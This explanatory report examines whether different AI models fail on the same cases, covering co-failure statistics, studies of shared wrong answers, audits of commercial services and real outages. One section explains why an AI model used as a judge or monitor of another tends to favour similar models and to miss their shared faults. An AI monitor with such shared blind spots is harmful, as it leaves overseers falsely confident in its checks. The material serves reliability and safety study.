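Every model in both groups gets two of the four questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on one. Two independent models that are each wrong half the time would also be wrong together on a quarter of the questions (½ × ½ = ¼), so the correlation between every pair is zero. Yet the co-failure rate is zero in group A and 25% in group B. A perfect router could answer all four questions correctly with group A but only three with group B.

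A majority vote reverses the result. Group A gets only one question right, because two of its models are wrong on each of the other three, while group B gets three right. The co-failure rate therefore shows how well the best possible choice among the models' answers could do, but it doesn't predict how well a vote will do. A hospital that plans to use a vote should measure how often the majority is wrong.

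It is hard to build a good router, a system that picks which model should answer each question. Chen tested four routers on a group of 15 models, and the best router achieved only 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, a result that could have been due to chance. One router was a language model that was told each model's strengths, and it chose the same model every time.

### Seventeen questions

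Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. About eight such failures (2.3%) would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Because there were so few joint failures, the 95% confidence interval for the co-failure rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, and a perfect router, which sends each problem to a model that can solve it if one exists, would have solved 94.8%.

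With numbers this small, mistakes in the answer key could matter. If the key to a problem is wrong, the grader marks every correct answer wrong, and the result looks the same as a problem that no model can solve. Nine or ten wrong keys, about 3% of the problems, would explain the gap between the prediction and the result. A grader that rejects correct answers because of how models write them could have the same effect. Chen describes no check of the mathematics keys, though someone could probably check the 17 problems by hand in a day or two.

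Chen did check the grading in a separate test on programming problems, keeping only the 63 of 140 problems for which the grader accepted a solution already known to be correct. All 18 models failed on five of these (7.9%), again more than their correlations predicted. Wrong answers in the key are a much less likely explanation here, but five problems are even weaker evidence than 17.

Whether models fail together also depends on the form of the question. Chen gave models 79 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model got each question right. Without the choices, all 18 models failed on ten of the questions. Guessing probably accounts for part of the difference. If 18 models each guessed independently among four choices, all of them would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that none of the models can answer without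 guessing. But the number of joint failures ranged from three, when an answer needed approval from only one of Chen's five AI judges, to 19, when it needed approval from all five.

The 67-model test left out versions of models designed to reason at length before answering, which usually do better at mathematics. The 5.2% is therefore not a good estimate of the share of these problems that the best current models would fail to solve.

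### Choosing models that fail differently

Measuring joint failures directly requires questions with known answers, and a hospital may have few letters that doctors have carefully checked. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to use models' responses to unrelated questions to predict which models would share wrong answers.

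They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to compare them. A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so it can shrink two texts more effectively together if they have patterns in common. Let C(x) be the compressed size of one response, C(y) that of another and C(xy) that of the two joined together. The distance between them is

[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

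If two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes alone, the distance between them is 0.3 if they compress to 1,300 bytes together and 0.9 if they compress to 1,900. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes in each response and repeated the comparison. They then removed the part of the distance that was predictable from the shuffled text, aiming to measure similarity in how models construct their answers, not just in length or choice of characters. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity.

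Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. This held after Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' ability and for how similar their responses were in meaning. But the relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22, and it fell to about half that with a better measure of meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not reliably predict whether models would share wrong answers.

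They then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar ability, and correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. On the remaining questions, no three models agreed, so the group gave no answer. Removing one wrong answer in ten is useful for a method that needs no answer key, but independent errors would give a far larger reduction. A hospital could use the method to choose which models to test on its own letters, but it would still need to run those tests.

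### Several ordinary systems or one good one

A health service with a fixed budget also has to choose between using several models and doing more work on one. In 1997, the software researcher Les Hatton argued that three ordinary programs would usually beat one excellent program, even if the three had correlated failures. He also thought the advantage would grow as the programs improved.

Littlewood and colleagues tested this idea with existing data. When they removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set, the advantage of voting tended to grow, though unevenly. But NASA's experiment seemed to show the opposite. Its researchers had run 20 programs under six sets of conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, and the factor was smallest where single programs were most reliable. If that pattern is general,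 extra models may help least in the systems people have worked hardest to make safe. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the effect could go either way.

In all these experiments, different systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining systems usually reduced failures, but by widely varying amounts, and sometimes the best single system did just as well. A hospital therefore can't calculate how often three models will all fail by multiplying their failure rates. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. If two models each fail on one letter in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will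 fail on about one letter in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 300 million carefully checked letters without a joint failure.

The hospital can still test the combination directly, by having doctors check a random sample of letters and counting how often the majority is wrong. This doesn't require assuming that the models fail independently. But a sample without mistakes gives no more assurance about the majority than it would about a single model.

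## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A hospital that wants a second opinion will probably choose among language models that a few companies have already trained. Researchers can easily compare these models because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is due to similarities between the models and how much is due to some questions being hard.

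### Building from the same parts

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that if decision-makers build their systems from the same training data or base model, those systems will fail the same people more often. To test it, they divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people independently, about 1% of people should be failed by both. If both systems fail 3% of people, the score is 3.

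One test of shared data used three models to predict from US census records whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same size. Sharing the sample generally raised the score across three datasets and four types of model, although in some runs it made no difference or even lowered it. Error rates were almost identical either way, so checking only the models' accuracy would not have revealed the problem. An audit by race could also have missed it, because the scores for racial groups stayed close to 1 even when those for individuals were higher.

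The results for shared base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models started from CLIP, a base model for images, and others from scratch. To the researchers' surprise, those trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same people, possibly because they had seen only the celebrity photographs and had all learned the quirks of that collection, whereas CLIP had learned from a much larger one.

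In similar tests with text, products that left every weight of the base model unchanged had the most failures in common. But the failures of products that kept 99.92% of the weights overlapped no more than those of products that had adjusted all of them. So a hospital can't judge how likely two products are to fail together from how much of a base model they share. Two products with different base models might fail together more often if their suppliers trained them on the same letters.

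### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. To exclude agreement on right answers, they took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched. The questions were multiple-choice and came from two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

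| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Usual number of choices | 10 | 4 |
| Matching wrong answers expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |
| Matching wrong answers observed | 42% | 60% |
| Pairs of models that matched more often than chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. A hospital that bought both to check one against the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

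Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimated that two HELM models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company added only about two points.

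Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28, on a scale where unrelated models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full version of this measure uses the probability each model gives to each choice, because two models split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two answers are nearly identical, even though their first choices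 differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different companies within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because companies use similar examples for that training.

They also doubted that a different internal design would make models much less alike, though their own figures are a little more encouraging. They tested Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. In four comparisons with models from other companies, a Mamba model was less than half as similar as a transformer from the same developer. These results cover only one family of models.

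If better models fail on the same cases, a second opinion loses much of its value as the models improve. Two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with independent errors, are both wrong 9% of the time. If each improves until it is wrong 10% of the time, but always on the same cases as the other, both are wrong 10% of the time.

The trend may not hold everywhere. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared 12 more recent models on common-sense questions in which a striking detail distracts from something more important. After an adjustment for ability, the five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker models whose weights anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in that group, was in all five of the least similar pairs.

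### When one model checks another

Developers often use one language model to grade another, and a hospital might use a second model to look for misdirected letters. This works badly for mistakes that both models make. Suppose the grader answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, a weaker model answers 70 correctly, and both are wrong on 15. If the grader uses its own answers as the key, it will mark as correct the 65 answers that both got right, plus any wrong answers that match. If each question has three wrong choices and the models pick among them at random, about five wrong answers will match, and the weaker model will get its true score of 70. At the 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues observed on HELM, nine will match, and it will get 74.

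Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues asked nine such judges to mark free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Every judge tended to favour models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

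Adding an automatic checker therefore improves detection least for the faults it shares with the model. A hospital could do a lot of checking and still learn nothing about how the model handles postscripts.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, the figure would have been 75%, because every firm would have picked the same quarter. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them may not have been a mistake.

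When each firm could hire only one person, firms made the best hires by using the latest model from each AI company. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy mattered more than variety. When all firms shared a single model, they made worse hires than under any other arrangement that used language models, but the applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, as the theory of hiring markets predicts.

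### Hard questions or similar models?

Both studies measured the models' agreement against a null model of independence, which is the agreement they expected from unrelated models. Both assumed that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. Goel and colleagues also assumed that a model is equally likely to get any question right. In practice, some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more plausible.

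Even unrelated systems fail together more often when some problems are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. If two unrelated models each get 70% of questions right and all the questions are equally hard, both will be wrong on 9% of them. If each instead gets 95% of an easy half right and 45% of a hard half, both will be wrong on about 15%.

Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Suppose that, of the models that get a question wrong, 80% choose one tempting answer and 10% choose each of the other two wrong answers. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then give the same answer 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure does not account for this, and that the most accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

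Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained why better models were more alike. They sorted questions by how many models had answered them correctly and found that the models were about equally similar at every level, though slightly more so on the hardest questions. This is some evidence that difficulty doesn't cause the trend, but it doesn't show how much unrelated models would agree on the same mixture of questions.

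In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan tried to answer that. (Garg had also worked on the study with Kim, and Raghavan had written the 2021 paper on hiring with Kleinberg.) They used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the ability of the students from the difficulty of the questions. It gives the chance that model j answers question i correctly as

Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

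Here θ is the model's ability, and d is higher for easier questions. The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 has a 93% chance of correctly answering a question with d = 1 and a 31% chance of correctly answering one with d = −1.

Jo and colleagues estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. They then subtracted each predicted chance of a right answer from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and checked whether the remainders were correlated between models. The remainders will be positively correlated if two models fail together more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulty predict. To allow for tempting answers, they treated each answer choice as a separate item, which turned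 the 14,042 HELM questions into 56,168 items.

The researchers used nearly the same HELM models as Kim and colleagues and a larger set from Hugging Face. Most pairs of AI models appeared strongly correlated under the earlier null models, and also under item response theory when all questions were treated as equally difficult. When the researchers accounted for differences in difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and the correlation for some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

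This does not prove that the models are independent, because a flexible enough null model can explain any agreement, as Jo and colleagues show mathematically. In the extreme case, a null model could include a hidden property of each question that determines exactly which models will get it right. That null model would fit the records perfectly and leave no agreement to explain, even if all the models were copies. When Jo and colleagues let models have up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero.

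Researchers therefore have to decide which causes of agreement to count as shared faults. Suppose a medical myth is common on the internet and every model has learned it. In item response theory, the myth is a tempting wrong answer and so part of the question's difficulty. Someone worried about shared training data would count it as a shared fault.

### How uniform models can hide their uniformity

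The second experiment in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* shows another problem. The computer estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so a weakness shared by every model in the study makes the affected questions look hard. If a hospital tested ten models that all overlooked postscripts, letters with postscripts would look very difficult, although any clerk could read them.

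Jo and colleagues showed that how closely related models' mistakes appear depends on which other models are in the analysis. They trained 40 random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The forests used the same method and data, so their mistakes should have been closely related. But when the researchers analysed the forests alone, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared only after they added other kinds of model, some of which succeeded where the forests failed. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM seemed unrelated until the analysis included models from other companies.

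Two explanations therefore fit what happened when Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the HELM analysis. The models may have agreed only because some questions are hard for all models. Or the models may be so alike that the analysis counted their shared weaknesses as question difficulty. Jo and colleagues could not tell which was right, because the HELM models differed almost entirely in overall accuracy. To find out, they would need models that are good and bad at different things.

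The Hugging Face models were more varied, and Jo and colleagues did conclude that there was some monoculture among them. When they allowed for two abilities instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These tended to match the models' developers and families, rather than their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring difficulty another way. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) warns that a single model's errors reflect both the difficulty of a question and that model's weaknesses. In their study of model diversity, Tieman and Markou used the other models in their sample to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match. This allows for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but it can't distinguish that from a weakness shared by every model in the sample.

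People's answers give a more independent measure of difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared language models with people on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, but the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was still right 72.5% of the time on the 43 puzzles that all three people had got wrong.

The format of a test can also create misleading patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the biggest cause of these groupings was a preference for particular answer letters. When Ali reordered the choices, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions, and most of it came from one small model. Referral letters have no lettered choices, so this kind of agreement would not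 help a hospital predict whether models will make the same mistakes in them.

### Between one opinion and many

Other researchers have worried about the opposite of monoculture, model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but disagree about individual people, so a person's result depends on which model an institution chooses. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested both ideas with 50 language models, four versions of the prompt and six prediction tasks, and found some support for each. The models were noticeably similar, but few people got an unfavourable decision from every model. Changing the prompt produced some variety even with a single model, which is more hopeful than the coding experiments, where prompts made little difference.

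This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' simulation, in which 20% of applicants got no interviews. Each firm rejected three-quarters of its applicants, so even moderately similar models would leave many people without an interview.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports much stronger similarity. For the paper, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chance of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. To calculate the error, Spiro subtracted 1 from each estimate if the event had happened and 0 if it hadn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models were effectively "a single oracle with noise".

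However, this calculation doesn't adjust for how difficult the questions are, which is a serious problem because of the way it measures errors. If several perfect forecasters predicted a series of coin tosses, they would all give heads a 50% chance every time, so they would all be 50 points too low on heads and 50 points too high on tails. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, although none of them had made a mistake. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

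Spiro did not estimate how much of the correlation came from unpredictable events, but the paper's accuracy figures allow a rough calculation. The Metaculus community's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If nobody could have forecast better than the community, that 0.084 was unavoidable, and it makes up about half of the models' squared error once their average bias is removed. Models whose other mistakes were unrelated would therefore still have an error correlation of about 0.5. The actual correlation is well above that, so the models probably do share some avoidable mistakes, but far fewer than a comparison with zero would suggest.

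All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated most in roughly the same subjects, so the models may have learned the habit from human writing. Spiro compared only five subjects, so this evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that people's and models' mistakes are unrelated.

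### Excess agreement and joint failure

These disputes are about excess agreement, meaning agreement beyond what some null model predicts. A hospital needs to estimate it when deciding whether another model would help. Suppose the hospital's model and a rival each misdirect 5% of letters, and both misdirect the same 2%. If those shared errors are scans too faded for any model to read, changing suppliers won't help, and the hospital should ask doctors for better copies. If both models instead overlook postscripts because their developers used similar training data, a model with different training might read those letters correctly.

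Both models send the same 2% of letters to the wrong place, and the effect on patients is the same whether this happens because the letters are hard or because the models are alike. A health ministry that wants to know how many people could be harmed together should count all the joint failures, including those on hard letters. As a share of all letters, these failures are the co-failure rate, which also limits how much anyone can gain by choosing among the models' answers. Similarly, the correlation of 0.77 limits the benefit of combining the three forecasting models, whatever caused it. If they are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance in one model's errors.

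A high correlation between two models' failures doesn't necessarily mean that they often fail together. If both models misdirect the same one letter in 10,000 and no others, the correlation is 1, but they both fail on only ten of the thousand hospitals' 100,000 letters a day. If each model misdirects one letter in five and their failures are unrelated, the correlation is zero, but they both fail on about 4,000 letters a day.

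The hospitals can also give clerks a sample of the letters that every model misdirected, which would tell them something about the cause without requiring a null model. If the clerks can't sort the letters either, the problem is probably in the letters. If the clerks sort them easily, the models share a weakness that people don't have. Sending such letters to a clerk would then fix the problem, but buying another model might not.

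## Audits and incidents in deployed systems that share parts

Most of the comparisons so far tested models that nobody was relying on at the time, using questions chosen by researchers. Evidence about systems in real use comes from audits of commercial services and from outages that disrupted many organisations at once.

### An audit of commercial services

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues used records of how services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies had handled eleven standard datasets between 2020 and 2022. The services recognised spoken commands, judged the emotion on faces, or classified text as positive or negative. For each task, three companies' services handled the same items. These were specialised products from before ChatGPT, so we can infer little about today's models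 from their error rates.

Toups and colleagues tested whether all three services failed on the same item more often than they would if their failures were independent. On recordings of spoken digits, Microsoft's service was wrong 21.7% of the time, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. With independent failures, all three would be wrong on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or 2.7%, of the recordings. They were actually all wrong on 12.9%.

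The table gives the same calculation for five of the datasets.

| Items | Error rate of the best service | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Spoken commands | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | Over 200 |
| Faces (largest dataset) | 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 6 |
| Film reviews | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Chinese takeaway reviews | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

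Joint failures exceeded the expected rate in all eleven datasets. The huge ratio for spoken commands is less alarming than it looks, because accurate services would almost never fail together by chance, so even a 1% joint failure rate is hundreds of times the expected rate. Comparing the joint failure rate with the best service's error rate is more practical. It was often about half, so when the best service was wrong, there was roughly an even chance that at least one of the other two was right.

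Some items are harder than others, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that this would produce joint failures even among unrelated services. Toups and colleagues found that differences in difficulty could reproduce their own results if about a quarter of the items were around 3.5 times as hard as average, which they considered quite extreme. If three services each fail on 10% of items, that much variation would raise joint failures from 1 item in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000.

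In one dataset, ten people had labelled the emotion in each photograph, and their answers suggest that difficulty only partly explains the shared failures. The services failed together more often on photographs that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that almost everyone labelled the same way. Similar training data or methods might explain those cases, but Toups and colleagues could not test this because the companies had disclosed too little about how they built the services. The audit therefore shows that commercial services failed together, but not that shared parts were the reason.

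They also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Both pairs were right or wrong together more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, and this tendency was stronger in the dermatologists than in the models. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected for patients with the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often than expected for those with the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. A hospital that replaces a second doctor with a second model may get a more independent opinion, but some groups of patients may benefit less than others.

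### Better services, same shared failures

The audit also bears on the claim that repairs make a widely used product safer. Amazon's service made 303 fewer errors on the 12,000 takeaway reviews in 2021 than in 2020, a drop of about 2.5 percentage points in its error rate. Of its errors in 2020, 36.7% were on reviews that Baidu's and Google's services both got wrong too, but these reviews made up only 11.6% of Amazon's corrections. Amazon's service corrected 78 of them and newly failed on 78 others that both rivals also got wrong, so its improvement did not reduce the number of reviews that all three services got wrong.

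Toups and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at all the cases in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. Both of the service's rivals had also failed on 27% of the items it could have corrected, but on only about 10% of those it did correct.

Littlewood had wondered whether shared failures would make up a growing fraction of the total as individual systems improved, but found little evidence either way. The audit suggests that they can. If a service makes 100 errors, 27 of them shared with its rivals, and corrects 20, including two shared ones, then 25 of the remaining 80 are shared. The shared fraction rises from 27% to 31%. Most customers of the improved service are still better off, since they use only one service, but those who have already tried the others gain least.

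The audit used test items, so it could not show what happened to anyone as a result. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups says the researchers did not know where companies had deployed the services or who the users were. The 2026 study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* filled part of this gap by tracking real job applications, but it covered only one vendor's customers, while the earlier audit compared rival companies.

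### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest recent common-mode failure involved ordinary software. In 2024, many large organisations used CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon. It runs in the innermost part of Windows, where malicious programs can't easily switch it off, but where a mistake can crash the whole machine. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sent customers small files of rules for recognising new attacks.

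CrowdStrike later found that one type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The fault had been on customers' machines since February 2024, but it had no effect at first because the early rules accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the missing value. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

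CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many were at airlines, banks and hospitals. In England, the failure disrupted the appointment and records system at most family doctors' practices.

A central fix is fast only if customers' machines still work well enough to receive it. This failure was obvious, and CrowdStrike had a corrected file within an hour and a half, but many machines crashed at every startup before they could download it. Staff had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows installations were running again six days later.

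The fault also reached customers through security updates they trusted. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program until others had tried them, but they could not delay the rule files, and CrowdStrike did not release those files in stages. In its review, the company cited the success of earlier rules of the same type as one reason for sending this one. This proven-in-use argument failed because none of the earlier rules had used the 21st field.

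A company that hosts an AI model can update every customer just as quickly. Recovery is easier, though, because a bad model doesn't usually stop customers' computers from working. OpenAI was able to restore the earlier GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. Restoring an old model helps less if the faulty one has taken actions, because it won't reverse them. For example, it won't correct patients' records that a faulty AI agent has changed.

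### Three AI services on one morning

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for many users. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages were common but it was unusual for all three services to go down together. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI fixed it about 34 minutes later, but a second period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, whose effects ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that its computing centre in Memphis had suffered an outage and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping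 Outages* reports that Grok's outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes.

Anthropic may have been one of those partners. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to use that Memphis data centre. But SpaceXAI has more than one data centre in the area, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers have identified no common cause. A link between Claude's outage and Grok's is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI has not publicly connected its routing error to Memphis.

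Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three services fails for an hour once a week, at random times. If they fail independently, all three will be down at once about every 180 years. If two of them always fail together because they share a data centre, all three will be down at once about every 19 months. Real outages probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, which would make both kinds of coincidence more common. So the timing does suggest some connection, but a connection between two of the companies would be enough to explain it.

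If the link was real, a hospital that kept Grok as a backup for Claude could have lost both at once, and comparing the models' answers would not have revealed the risk.

### A week of outages in November 2026

Two months later, a series of seemingly unrelated failures disrupted email, flights and banking in the United States. The table draws on Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, and Walker (2026), *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*.

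| Date | Organisation | What happened | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email service down for nearly a day, with 450 million users | Two bugs, one of them three months old, with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | More than 12,000 flights cancelled | A router problem in Arkansas, and a flood of traffic that destabilised old equipment |
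| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delays to transactions involving other banks | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Several of its pilots' applications down for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Classified internal network down | None, except that it was not an attack |

Officials ruled out cyberattacks but suggested other links between the failures. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed companies' efforts to patch vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of flaws that year, through Project Glasswing and similar efforts, and administrators were hurrying to fix them. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, said AI systems that write and change code might be contributing. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a newspaper report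 in which experts traced most of the failures to attempts to fix flaws that AI had found.

Other experts disagreed. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". She described them as cascading failures, in which a small fault pushes work onto other parts of a system until those fail too. This fits Microsoft's account, in which servers became overloaded during recovery. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said that people tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

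The organisations' explanations, as Walker and Deutscher report them, don't settle the dispute. None mentions a security patch, but "an internal software bug" could easily be one introduced while patching. Microsoft's second bug appeared only a day before its outage, which suggests a recent change but doesn't show what the change was for.

Hurried patching would also be a looser kind of shared cause than the CrowdStrike update, because the organisations would not need to have any fault in common. If they all had to change their software faster and test it less, each would be more likely to fail in the same few weeks, and we should see more outages than usual. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received nearly six million reports from the US in the week to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But over the previous 30 days it had counted three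 major outages, when five was typical. The week was bad because large services failed close together, and there is no sign in the monthly count that outages had become more frequent.

Several of these outages were probably unrelated, and patching may have contributed to some of them, but the organisations have not yet published full accounts.

### What regulators and insurers expect

Financial authorities worry about a different kind of joint failure, in which every system keeps running but they all lead firms to act in the same way. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, warned that AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and react to a shock in similar ways, making it worse. It also warned that a weakness in a widely used model could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk. The committee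 presented these as possibilities, and the precedent it cited was the 2008 financial crisis, when many firms mispriced risk together without using modern AI.

A closer precedent comes from automated trading. In August 2007, many hedge funds that used computers to choose shares lost heavily within a few days, although the overall market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry. This would have hurt other funds whose models had picked similar shares, and forced some of them to sell too. Khandani and Lo had to infer this by simulating a typical strategy, because funds keep their positions secret. If they are right, similar choices were enough to spread one fund's losses to other funds, without any model needing to malfunction.

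Insurers have their own reasons to care whether customers fail together. An insurer can afford to cover many businesses because it expects only a few to claim at any one time. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study called *The AI Resilience Challenge*. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that it distinguishes two dangers:

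- **Concentration risk** comes from relying on the same supplier, model or cloud service, so that one interruption stops many businesses.
- **Correlation risk** comes from systems that work alike, so that they make similar bad decisions even though none of them has stopped.

Buying from several suppliers may not reduce a business's risk if the products are built on the same base model or were trained on similar data. The study recommends that businesses trace what their AI products depend on and test whether important work can continue when a system misbehaves.

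The study is based on 50 interviews, and 36 of the people interviewed were Zurich executives. It did not measure how often AI systems fail together or how much this costs, so it is evidence of what insurers fear. Zurich also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026), the study argues that such risks are becoming harder to price, and an insurer could use that argument to justify higher premiums or narrower cover. But an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay for the mistake, so its concern is probably sincere. The university is not disinterested either, since it was already working with Zurich on AI, as Zurich Insurance Group (2025) had announced.

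### Wrong answers that nobody connects

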